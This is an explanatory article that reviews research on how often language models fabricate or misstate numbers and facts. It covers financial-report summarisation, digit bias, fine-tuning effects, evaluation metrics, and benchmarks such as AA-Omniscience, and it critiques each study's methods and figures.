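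The study's lead author therefore checked numbers by hand in the summaries of 20 reports. For each number, he looked up every sentence in the report that contained the same value. If none fitted, he searched the whole report before classifying the error. The percentages below are shares of all the numbers he checked.

| Type of error | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
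| Arithmetic error | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Rounding error | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Context mismatch | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |
| Sum of the four types | 4.85% | 3.97% | 4.92% |
| Total given in the paper's text | 6.48% | 3.97% | 5.74% |

Cao and colleagues do not explain why two of their totals are higher than the sums. Either way, the models of the time got roughly one number in twenty wrong, and context mismatch was the most common error for all three. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 avoided fabrications and arithmetic errors because it mostly copied numbers, whereas Claude 2 attempted more calculations. In one arithmetic error, a summary put a company's unsecured term loans at $600 million, although the report listed loans of $300 million and $250 million.

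These percentages are based on very small counts. GPT-4's 20 summaries contained about six numbers each, or about 120 in total, so its 3.28% error rate is about four mistakes. The work also depended on one person's judgment, which is not always easy to follow. For example, the paper illustrates a context mismatch with a summary stating that marketplace subscriptions made up 89% of a company's revenue in 2018. The quoted passage from the report gives 89% for both 2017 and 2018, so the summary looks correct.

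When Cao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for specific numbers, including those in tables, it used 18.9 numbers per summary instead of 5.8, and the share that did not appear in the report rose from 8% to 17%. They did not establish how many of the extra numbers absent from the report could be derived from it. Another prompt split the task into steps and told the model not to fabricate numbers and to check its calculations. In a sample of ten summaries, GPT-4 then made far fewer errors, but Claude 2.1 did not improve.

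### Tables in company filings

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on the same kind of document. They took sentences from the 2024 filings of 453 large American companies, hid one number at a time, and asked a model to restore it from the filing's tables and the neighbouring sentences. This produced 2,406 questions. The filings had an average of 19 tables each, so the model first had to find the right one.

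Scoring such a test requires a rule for when two numbers are the same, because "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" should match. Zhang and colleagues convert both to plain values, v and v′, and find the precision of each from its last non-zero digit. If p is the coarser of the two precisions, the numbers match when

round(v ÷ p) = round(v′ ÷ p).

For the invented company, an answer of "$410m" matches the true $412m because p is $10m and both values round to 41 units of it. By the same rule, "$400m" would pass but "$420m" would not. This is a lenient test when the exact figure matters. There is no comparable rule for names, because names can't be rounded.

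Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of the numbers correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. Smaller open models did much worse, with Llama 3.1 8B at 47.5%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may well do better.

Models often made scale errors, such as answering "$150" instead of "$150 million". Correcting these errors alone would have raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 37.0% to 57.7%. So the model had often found the right entry in the table but left out the unit, which filings usually state once, above the columns.

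The paper's case study shows a subtler failure. A fund had bought a 90% interest in a venture, which in turn paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre called Mohawk Commons. The hidden number was the price of the fund's stake. A table gave the mortgage debt belonging to an 18.1% share of the property as $7.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned as follows:

- total debt: 7.2 ÷ 0.181 ≈ $39.7 million
- money the owners put in: 62.1 − 39.7 = $22.4 million
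- the fund's share: 0.90 × 22.4 ≈ $20.2 million, which is correct.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the debt and answered 0.90 × 62.1 = $55.9 million. They multiplied correctly but used the wrong quantity, so a calculator would not have prevented the error. An "arithmetic error" can therefore be a mistake about what to calculate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as calculations get more complex, and that even the best models fail on 10–20% of calculations with three or more quantities. The main test set contained only ten such calculations, so 10–20% means one wrong answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two from Claude Sonnet 4. A smaller set of questions, which financial experts had classified, supports the trend better. On that set, GPT-4.1 got 94% of simple look-ups right but only 73% of calculations with two quantities.

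Zhang and colleagues asked about a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that a model could infer it from the filing. They concede that this may have removed the hardest cases. It may also have favoured those three models. Every question had an answer, so the test did not measure what a model does when a table lacks the figure it needs.

### Tokens and letters

Models get numbers wrong partly because they write them token by token, as they do words. Some models use one token per digit, while others, including Llama 3.1 8B, have tokens that contain several digits. A model that works digit by digit needs three predictions to write "412" and produces the 4 before the rest. To write "8.4%" as the result of a subtraction and a division, it must produce the 8 first, so unless it has already written out those steps, the network has to do the whole calculation while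 producing a single token. Shao and colleagues mention unsuitable tokenization, along with weak reasoning, among the explanations earlier researchers had offered for numerical hallucination.

Grammar also does little to rule out wrong numbers, because almost any percentage makes a fluent sentence after "Revenue grew by".

Letter counting shows the effect of tokens most clearly. When DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, it probably received the name as a few tokens instead of eight letters. A model can count the Ds only if it has learned how each token is spelled and uses that knowledge. Kalai and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before answering, gets such questions right by spelling the word out and counting.

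Models may also represent the quantities in their input poorly. *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* examined the internal activity of summarising models that were among the best of their time. These models captured the input's quantities less well than simpler baselines did, which suggests one source of wrong numbers in their summaries. The models predate today's chatbots, so the result may not apply to them.

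### A preference for small digits

Shao and colleagues investigated whether models inherit a bias towards particular digits from their training text. Benford's law, named after the physicist Frank Benford, describes how often a digit d comes first in many real-world collections of numbers:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under Benford's law, 30% of numbers start with the digit 1 and less than 5% start with 9. Shao and colleagues found a similar skew in a 22-terabyte collection of text used to train open models.

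They then built a test of seven kinds of mathematical problem, such as multiplication, simple equations and continuing a sequence. Each kind had more than 1,000 examples, and every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often across the correct answers. An unbiased model would therefore write each digit about 10% of the time. All six open models they tested wrote too many small digits. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral-7B produced, and the first wrong digit in its incorrect answers was even more likely to be small.

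In a simpler task, Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last term of a sequence. When the sequence ended in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, it used 1.81 instead of 8.26. When the sequence ended in 7.43, 8.51, 1.05, it used the last term, 1.05. Across many such sequences, it was more accurate when the last term contained low digits than high ones.

Shao and colleagues converted the model's intermediate states into predictions, layer by layer, to find where the preference for small digits arises. It appeared mostly in the final layers, where they traced it to neurons that favour particular digits. Across the whole model, the strength of these neurons' preferences closely followed how often the digits appeared in the training text (a correlation of 0.949).

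They tested this explanation by switching off the 0.01% of neurons that most strongly favoured the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. In four models and four kinds of problem, the share of 1s fell every time. Some errors also disappeared. For example, one model had miscopied 14100 from an equation as 14110, but copied it correctly with those neurons off.

The intervention changed accuracy only slightly, from a loss of 1.42 percentage points to a gain of 1.34, because it made some right answers wrong while correcting others. On simple equations, for example, it corrected 5.05% of all Qwen2.5-7B's answers, but accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so it must also have made about 4.4% wrong that had been right. Almost any disturbance to a network will change some answers in both directions, so the corrected answers are weaker evidence of a cause than Shao and colleagues suggest.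 They do not claim to have shown that the training text causes the bias, since that would require training models on different text. They also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Digit bias may help explain why a model writes 14110 for 14100, but it explains little about why a model gives a staff number when the report has none.

### Fine-tuning that taught a model to add figures

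Li and Liu studied that second question by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, and companies use it to adapt a general model to a field such as finance. Li and Liu trained a "finance-text" version on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. For a "finance-and-numeracy" version, they added 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises.

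All three models then summarised the same 240 passages. Of these, 160 were artificial and 80 came from real 10-K filings. Half of the passages contained explicit figures such as sums of money, and half contained no absolute quantities, though they could include percentages. Li and Liu sorted unsupported content into three levels by how hard it is to detect:

- overt: an amount with a currency marker, such as "USD 1.3 billion"
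- covert but explicit: a quantity without a currency marker, such as "3.3 billion"
- covert and implicit: a claim such as "maintained stable debt levels", or an unsupported percentage.

A program flagged overt fabrication in 5.4% of the original model's summaries, 82.5% of the finance-text model's and 90.8% of the finance-and-numeracy model's. For covert but explicit quantities, the rates were 3.3%, 34.6% and 45.8%. At the implicit level, they were 17.9%, 3.8% and 13.3%, but these figures mean little because the program often flagged the original model's faithful paraphrases, such as "remained stable". Two people checked a sample of the outputs and agreed closely on overt cases but much less on implicit ones.

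The paper's abstract gives 98% for the finance-and-numeracy model, but the body consistently gives 90.8%. The detailed counts support the lower figure, with 218 of 240 summaries flagged. For the original model, the counts show 15 flagged summaries, which would be 6.3% rather than the reported 5.4%.

The overall rates hide large differences between the kinds of passage. The table shows the share of summaries flagged for overt fabrication.

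| Passages | Number | Original model | Finance-text | Finance-and-numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, no figures | 80 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real filings, no figures | 40 | 2.5% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Artificial, with figures | 80 | 0% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Real filings, with figures | 40 | 35.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |

The original model's 35.0% on real filings with figures reflects false positives, because the program flagged amounts that the model had copied correctly. It may have made the same mistake with the other models. Passages without figures allow the fairest comparison, because any sum of money in the summary can't have come from the passage. On these passages, the rates were 0.8% for the original model, 96.7% for the finance-text model and 90.0% for the finance-and-numeracy model. Fine-tuning on financial text made the model add sums of money that it had almost always left out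 before.

The evidence is weaker for Li and Liu's other main claim, that training in calculation makes fabrication worse. The rise from 82.5% to 90.8% comes entirely from artificial passages with figures. In the other three groups, the finance-and-numeracy model did no worse than the finance-text model, and on real filings it did somewhat better.

Li and Liu also recognised that the difference might have arisen because the finance-and-numeracy model was trained on more examples. As a control, they trained another version on the same total number, 3,500, all of them financial writing. Overt fabrication appeared in 64.6% of its summaries, and they concluded that the kind of data mattered, not the amount. But on artificial passages this version repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for fabrication. They concede that this lowers the 64.6%, but maintain that it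 does not affect the 26.2-point gap between the control and the finance-and-numeracy model. The repetition must affect the gap too, because they calculated the gap from the 64.6%.

The models often repeated the same fabricated figures. The finance-text model put "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries, and the finance-and-numeracy model put "USD 1011 million" in 50% of its summaries, while the original model used neither figure. Li and Liu call this template injection, meaning that the model has memorised what a financial summary usually contains and inserts it regardless of what is in the passage.

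One passage said that data-centre revenue had risen 142% and gave no sums of money. The original model repeated the 142%. The finance-text model reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a fall in operating income. In one short summary, the finance-and-numeracy model miscopied data-centre growth as 14%, invented other figures and said that net debt was stable, which is a claim about size without a numeral.

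### Computing correctly and leaving numbers out

Li and Liu use these results to separate two abilities. Numerical competence is the ability to calculate correctly when a task requires it. Numerical discipline is the tendency to leave out absolute quantities when the input gives no basis for them. They measure it on the passages without figures:

discipline = 1 − share of summaries with overt fabrication.

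This gives 99.2% for the original model, 3.3% for the finance-text model and 10.0% for the finance-and-numeracy model. By the paper's own measure, the model trained on calculation did slightly better than the finance-text model, though both did very poorly.

Li and Liu tested the models' arithmetic with 50 financial calculations. The original model got none of them right, even allowing an error of 1%, while a version trained only on calculation exercises came within 1% on 32% of them. Yet the original model almost never invented an amount of money in a summary, which is good evidence that avoiding invented figures does not depend on being able to calculate. Li and Liu did not report how the calculation-only version behaved when summarising, which would have shown more directly whether training on calculations makes a model more likely to invent figures.

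The distinction also applies to the errors about the invented company. "Revenue grew 12%" reflects poor competence, assuming the model tried to work it out, and better arithmetic would correct it. "The company employs 2,100 people" and "Headcount was stable" reflect poor discipline, and no calculation could correct them because the report contains nothing to calculate from. The test by Zhang and colleagues measures only competence, so a model could score highly on it and still fill every gap in a report with a plausible figure.

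The fine-tuning results come from one small model, old by 2026, that was fine-tuned on largely artificial examples. The particular figures it memorised depend on those examples. Larger models might keep more of their tendency to abstain after fine-tuning, as Li and Liu acknowledge, or they might invent figures that suit a company's size and industry and are harder to spot. Among current models that nobody has fine-tuned for finance, some models of late 2026 rarely guess when told to abstain if unsure, while others still guess most of the time.

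## What did surveys find across text-generation tasks?

Besides summarising financial reports, language models translate, hold conversations, describe tables and caption pictures. An unsupported sentence may be a serious fault in one task and harmless in another. Ji and colleagues compared six such tasks in a 2022 survey, which they later revised. At the time, researchers usually trained a separate system for each task, so each task had its own data and its own standard for acceptable errors.

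| Task | Source | Example of a hallucination | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive summarization (summarising in new words) | The document | The article says that a man is running for mayor, and the summary says that he has won | Very low |
| Dialogue | The conversation so far and any facts the system receives | The data lists a hotel as moderately priced, and the reply puts it in a high price range | Higher, especially in casual chat |
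| Generative question answering | Knowledge of the world, often through retrieved documents | The Dow Jones covers 30 "stock indexes" (it covers 30 companies) | Low |
| Data-to-text | A table or database record | The table gives a basketball team 18 wins and 5 losses, and the report says 18-4 | Very low |
| Machine translation | The sentence in the original language | "Mike goes to the bookstore" becomes "Jerry doesn't go to the bookstore" | Low where an error could do harm |
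| Vision-language generation | An image | The caption puts a mirror on a chest of drawers that has none | Low |

Ji and colleagues explicitly rate tolerance for hallucination only in summaries, table descriptions and dialogue. They allow dialogue more freedom because a chatbot should be engaging as well as accurate. The other three entries are based on their remarks about the harm errors cause.

### Summaries

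The best-known early rate comes from a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, in which three annotators compared each summary with its BBC article. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common. By this count, 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries from four systems contained a hallucination, depending on the system, as did 76.9% of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists.

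The journalists' introductions often included background that the article left out, but as far as anyone knows, none of it was invented. Maynez and colleagues presumed the introductions were factual and did not check them. If they were, the journalists' hallucination rate falls from 76.9% to almost nothing when summaries are judged against the facts instead of the article. For the best of the four systems, the rate falls only from 73.1% to 65.3%.

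People and machines differed more clearly in how often they misused material that was in the article. The systems did so in 16.9% to 19.9% of their summaries, compared with 7.4% for the journalists.

Other studies of the period produced very different rates. Ji and colleagues cite 25% from Falke and colleagues, who examined three other summarization systems, and 74% from Zhong and colleagues for a collection of summarized conversations. *FEQA* (2020), by Durmus, He and Diab, helps to explain the spread. Its annotators judged about 61% of one convolutional system's summaries of BBC articles unfaithful, whereas Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in 78.5% for the same kind of system and the same article collection. The *FEQA* annotators first set aside sentences that made no sense, which may account for part of the gap. *FEQA* also found that systems trained on the CNN/Daily Mail collection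 mostly copied phrases from the article and were significantly more faithful.

### Conversations

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, examined chatbots that are meant to base their replies on a short passage of facts. They first checked the human conversations that the chatbots learned from. Two linguists read 200 replies from the best-known collection, Wizard of Wikipedia, and found unsupported content in 62% of them. About a third of that 62% were entirely unsupported, and the rest were partly supported. Two other collections had rates of 66.5% and 63.9%.

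Dziri and colleagues counted as a hallucination anything that a reader could not infer from the passage, including opinions, feelings and personal experiences, so these figures do not mean that people were wrong in most of what they said. If the passage describes a tennis player, the reply "I saw him play once" is a hallucination under their rule. Such personal remarks made up about half of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia and more in the other two collections.

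The chatbots mostly made things worse. On Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2 hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies and a second system, DoHA, in 68.5%. A third, CTRL, was specially trained to stay close to the passage and avoid subjective remarks, and it hallucinated in only 36.0%. However, another 42.0% of CTRL's replies were faithful but uncooperative, mostly because it copied large parts of the passage without regard to the conversation. Its hallucination rate alone therefore greatly overstates how good it was to talk to.

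Some dialogue systems have a narrower job, such as putting a hotel's details into a sentence. Researchers can then count errors against a list of required facts, or slots. The slot error rate is

(p + q) / N,

where p is the number of missing slots, q the number of added ones and N the number in the input. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the input gives a hotel's name and its moderate price range, and the reply adds that the hotel is in San Diego. With one added slot and two in the input, the slot error rate is 50%, even if the hotel really is in San Diego.

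### Tables, answers, translations and pictures

For data-to-text systems, the rate Ji and colleagues report is for the training data. WikiBio, a dataset for generating short biographies, pairs the information box of a Wikipedia page with the first sentence of the article. Dhingra and colleagues found that 62% of these sentences contained information missing from the box. A system trained on them learns to add facts that are not in its input, much as summarization systems trained on the BBC introductions learned to add figures.

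Errors with numbers are common in this task. In the basketball example, the model also wrote that Houston had won "six of their last seven" games, although the table covered only one game and the season's totals. Ji and colleagues complain that models rarely give numbers special treatment and that automatic measures of hallucination do not either.

The surveys give no hallucination rate for question answering, which lacked even a standard definition of hallucination at the time. Part of the difficulty is that a wrong answer can arise either because the search component fetched irrelevant documents or because the model misused good ones. Su and colleagues tried to estimate faithfulness by taking questions with known short answers and checking how often a system's long answer contained the short one. Nobody had tested whether this measure agreed with human judgment, and a long answer could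 contain the correct short answer but be wrong elsewhere.

Ji and colleagues also describe a test by Lin and colleagues with 817 questions in 38 categories. Its results suggested that, among GPT-3 and its contemporaries, larger models were better at learning common falsehoods from the web, and that further training was therefore a more promising remedy than making models bigger.

The survey gives no hallucination rate for translation either, because researchers had not agreed on how to distinguish hallucinations from ordinary mistakes. Extreme cases are obvious. One system translated a German sentence about the need for stricter controls as "Blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by more text like it. Other systems repeated a phrase over and over, and some detection methods looked for such repetition.

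For image captions, Rohrbach and colleagues devised a measure called CHAIR, which comes in two forms:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions.

CHAIR_i is the percentage of objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image. If a caption mentions a chest of drawers and a mirror, and the image has no mirror, its CHAIR_i is 50%. Ji and colleagues describe the measure this way in words, but their formula divides by the number of objects in the "ground truth" instead. If the reference captions listed ten objects, the same mistake would score 10% under that formula. The measure also needs a fixed list of objects, 80 in the original version, and does not count anything outside it. Ji and colleagues report no typical scores.

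### How researchers measure hallucination

The oldest automatic measures, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count the words an output shares with a text that a person wrote for the same input. Some later measures compare the output with the source as well, or with the source alone. PARENT, for example, checks a description of a table against both the table and a human description of it. Counting shared words is easy but insensitive to meaning. For example, "Revenue fell to $412m" shares three of its four words with "Revenue grew to $412m". Maynez and colleagues compared the scores with their annotators' judgments of faithfulness and found a rank correlation of only 0.197 for the best version of ROUGE, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

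The human text may also be a poor standard, as the journalists' summaries were. According to *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025), several groups doubted the human summaries in standard datasets, so they had people compare outputs with the source documents instead.

Entailment models capture meaning better. Given two texts, they estimate whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. To detect hallucinations, researchers use the source as the first text and the output as the second. Maynez and colleagues found that this method had the highest correlation with faithfulness, at 0.431. When they used it to pick one of four systems' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system.

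Most of the selected summaries are still unfaithful. Entailment models usually learn from pairs of single sentences, so they handle long documents poorly, and Laban and colleagues got better results by splitting documents into sentences. A system can also pass the check by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. Ji and colleagues warn that entailment models may also miss small additions, for example by accepting "Putin is U.S. president" as a consequence of "Putin is president". They also cite evidence that models for checking claims are unreliable with negations, numbers and comparisons, which makes them least dependable for detecting quantitative hallucinations.

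In question-answer checks, such as the one in *FEQA*, one model writes questions from the summary, a second answers them from the source document, and a program compares the answers with those in the summary. A mismatch suggests a hallucination. However, either model can make a mistake, or the question can miss the error. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a summary saying that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed. The article gave the same answer, coal, so the nonsensical summary passed. In their study, the method had a correlation of just 0.044 with faithfulness, although Ji and colleagues report that the developers of such checks found much closer agreement with human judgment than older measures achieved.

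Another approach splits a text into single claims and checks each one. Early versions turned sentences into triples. A program would extract (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1961) from "Brad Pitt was born in 1961" and compare it with the triple from a reference text, which gives 1963. Language models can now do the splitting and write each claim as a short sentence. The result shows which claim is unsupported, but any mistake in extraction carries over into the score. The measured hallucination rate also depends on how the text is split. Suppose a summary says that revenue grew 12% to $412m, when only the $412m is right. The rate is 100% if this counts as one claim and 50% if it counts as two.

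Human annotation is still the standard for judging automatic measures. It is slow and expensive, which keeps samples small, and annotators disagree. The *FEQA* annotators agreed less often about summaries that reworded their articles heavily. The choice of annotators can also change the measured rate by several points, even when the text is the same. Dziri and colleagues had linguists label 200 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and crowd workers label another 4,000. The linguists found hallucination in 62% of their replies, and the crowd workers found it in 74.4%. With a sample of 200, chance could shift the result by about seven percentage points, which is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The linguists also agreed with each other more closely, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.75 for the crowd workers.

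The newest method uses a language model as a judge, giving it the output and often the source. This makes it practical to grade thousands of replies, but the judge may hallucinate too. Without a source, it can rely only on its parametric knowledge. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) summarises a study by Qian and colleagues that found four types of bias in such judges.

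### From separate systems to general models

By 2025, one general model could do all the text tasks that Ji and colleagues had covered, and the surveys changed accordingly. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) still briefly cover summaries, translation and dialogue, and they add paraphrasing and computer code. They give more space to medicine, finance and law, where the same chatbot may do several of these tasks in one conversation. They also observe that models hallucinate less often when they only choose from fixed options, such as when classifying a review as positive or negative.

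Ji and colleagues compared generated text with its source, but the standard of comparison later moved towards the facts. Alansari and Luqman define hallucination as fluent content that is inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. They keep the terms intrinsic and extrinsic, but their example of an intrinsic hallucination is a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. The user had supplied no document, so the answer contradicts a known fact rather than a source. Hallucination rates from 2020 and 2025 may therefore measure different things under the same label.

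Later surveys also divided the causes of hallucination into more categories. Ji and colleagues had used two, one for data and one for training and inference (when a finished model writes text). *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) treats data, training and inference as three separate stages. Alansari and Luqman distinguish six, adding model design, fine-tuning and evaluation.

The older concern about training data was that source and target texts didn't match, as in WikiBio. The later surveys focus more on problems in the web text used to train general models, including popular errors, contradictory sources, outdated facts and subjects that appear too rarely for a model to learn.

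Both the earlier and the later surveys identify a mismatch between training and use as a possible cause. In training, a model learns to predict each word of a text from correct earlier words, but in use it has to continue from its own words, so one mistake can lead to others. The later surveys add that training on human preferences may reward a definite answer when the model lacks the knowledge to give one.

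At inference, randomness in choosing the next token can produce an unlikely and false continuation, and vague prompts allow the model to invent details. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a request to explain "recent breakthroughs in energy". A model might respond by describing a non-existent solar cell attributed to a non-existent Dr. Sarah Lin, with a year and an efficiency of 95%.

The evidence for these causes is uneven. Dziri and colleagues offered the problem of a model continuing from its own words only as a hypothesis and left it for others to test, but Alansari and Luqman list it among the causes. Lamba and colleagues include cultural bias, with the example of models that suggest ravioli or whiskey when an Arabic prompt calls for local food or drink. Such suggestions are a defect, but they are neither false nor fabricated, so they hardly fit Lamba and colleagues' definition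 of hallucination.

The way Lamba and colleagues selected articles is a further weakness. They started with 157 and kept 112 after a first screening. They then dropped 58 because the full text was unavailable, the most common reason for exclusion at that stage, and ended with 30. They wanted representative and influential examples of each technique, and concede that they may have missed newer work. This selection is reasonable for a catalogue of methods, but nobody can use it to estimate how often models hallucinate.

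The surveys agree that hallucination has several causes, that no single detection method works everywhere, and that no remedy, including prompting, removes it completely. But they draw on many of the same papers, and the later surveys cite the earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent experiments would be.

### The evidence in medicine

Heydari and Alavi's scoping review of hallucination in medicine and medical education shows that a large literature may contain few experiments. A scoping review maps the research on a subject without necessarily estimating the size of an effect. They searched four databases for English-language work from January 2018 to July 2026 and found 2,051 records, of which 842 were duplicates. They excluded 1,140 more after reading titles and abstracts and 48 after reading the full texts. Of the 21 sources that remained,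 five were empirical and 16 were reviews, conceptual papers or opinion pieces.

Kim, Li, Sriram, Xia and Qian each led one of the five. The table shows what they measured, as Heydari and Alavi report it.

| Study | What it examined | One of its main results |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | General and specialised models on medical tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.9%, the medical model MedGemma 61.9% |
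| Li and colleagues | Eight systems in four pharmacy scenarios | 75% of models overlooked reasons not to give a drug |
| Sriram and colleagues | Answers about urology, with and without retrieved documents | The answers with documents were better in 88.5% of cases |
| Xia and colleagues | Models that interpret medical images | Factual accuracy improved by 43.8% with retrieval |
| Qian and colleagues | AI support for students who direct their own learning | 93.1% accuracy in evaluating reliability |

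These percentages all measure different things: a test score, a share of systems, a share of comparisons, an improvement and the accuracy of a check. None is the share of a model's statements that were hallucinated. Heydari and Alavi say they did not combine the results into one estimate because the sources differed too much in design, model, setting, outcome measures and definition of hallucination.

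Even single figures can be hard to interpret. Heydari and Alavi also report from the pharmacy study that 90% "lacked localization", meaning adaptation to local conditions. The 90% cannot be a share of the eight systems, because seven out of eight is 87.5%. It may be a share of individual answers.

Heydari and Alavi found that all five studies met every criterion of the checklist they used, but they warn against reading this as an overall verdict on quality. The samples were often small. The urology study used 150 questions, and part of Kim and colleagues' work used 20 published cases. Qian and colleagues studied educational support in general, and Heydari and Alavi say only that the framework could be adapted for medical students.

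The review's strict criteria may have excluded useful experiments. Of the 48 articles rejected at the last step, 19 did not focus directly on hallucination, and some of these may have measured wrong medical answers under another name. A broader search would probably have found more data but no common measure of hallucination.

A single pooled rate would also have been of little use to a hospital considering a particular model. The five studies tested systems as different as Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even in late 2026 models differ widely in how often they guess when told to abstain if unsure.

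## How often do current models hallucinate?

The measured hallucination rate of a single model varies widely between tests. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 family, released in August 2025, hallucinated at a rate of about 1% without web search on LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented subjects. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites that result, but GPT-5 in its reasoning mode averaged 64.8% on the paper's own test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 81% for GPT-5.

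All three figures can be right, because the tests differ in how obscure the questions are, what counts as a hallucination, and what the testers divide the number of hallucinations by. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 30. Its developer could truthfully report a hallucination rate of 10% of all questions, 14% of the answers the model gave, or 25% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

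### Hard questions from memory

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and rewrote or removed ambiguous ones. Each question has one short answer, often a date, name or number. The model gets no documents or search tool, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

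One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the replies. Under its instructions, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain of the value, the question counts as not attempted.

Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores from the numbers of correct answers (c), partially correct answers (p), incorrect answers (i) and abstentions (a):

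accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds, and an abstention scores 0. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, so a model that abstains instead of guessing has a lower rate.

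At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Out of every 100 questions, it failed to answer 61 fully correctly and gave wrong answers to about 49 (81% of 61), which puts its index at about −10.

The table gives the same calculation for four models. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the hallucination rate is calculated from its accuracy of 36% and its index of 4.8. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

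| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31 | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 and gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, but it also answered far fewer questions correctly. When either model gave a definite answer, it was wrong slightly more often than right. Haiku's lower rate is useful mainly to someone who can take the questions it leaves unanswered elsewhere, such as to a search engine.

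Most of these models often guessed despite the instruction. None of the 36 models got more than 39% of the questions right, but 35 of them attempted at least 65% and the other attempted 42%. Only three models scored above 0 on the index, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question.

The figures do not describe everyday use, because Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer and tested them on leading models to keep the set difficult. A model with a hallucination rate of 81% will still almost certainly name the capital of France correctly.

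### From the launch to version 1.1

A year later, models answered far more of the questions correctly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the test without the questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives the results as of the start of November. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, even though the remaining questions were harder on the whole. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

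Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Carbon was second with 11% on the company's own page, though some secondary accounts attribute the 4% figure to it. Command A+ was third with 14%.

Accuracy and restraint vary separately, as the formulas make clear. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 questions in 100 right, and an index of 46 means that it got about 22 wrong. Those 22 came from the 32 it failed to answer fully correctly, so its hallucination rate was roughly 69%. For Carbon, an accuracy of x% has to satisfy

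x − 0.11 × (100 − x) = 54,

which makes x about 59. Carbon therefore got about 59 right and only 5 wrong. Argon's index was no higher than 46, since it was not among the top three, and with a hallucination rate of 4% this means that it got at most about 48 right. The most cautious model knew a good deal less than the most knowledgeable one.

Claude Fable 5.1 gave nine more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. Someone who can check every answer may still prefer it.

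The new version also complicates comparisons over time. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, got 20 wrong and abstained on 20, its index is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If the testers remove 20 questions that it got right, its index falls to 25, although the model hasn't changed. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate excludes correct answers. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on the new version for this reason. The hallucination rate should be less affected, at least for models that answered the removed questions correctly.

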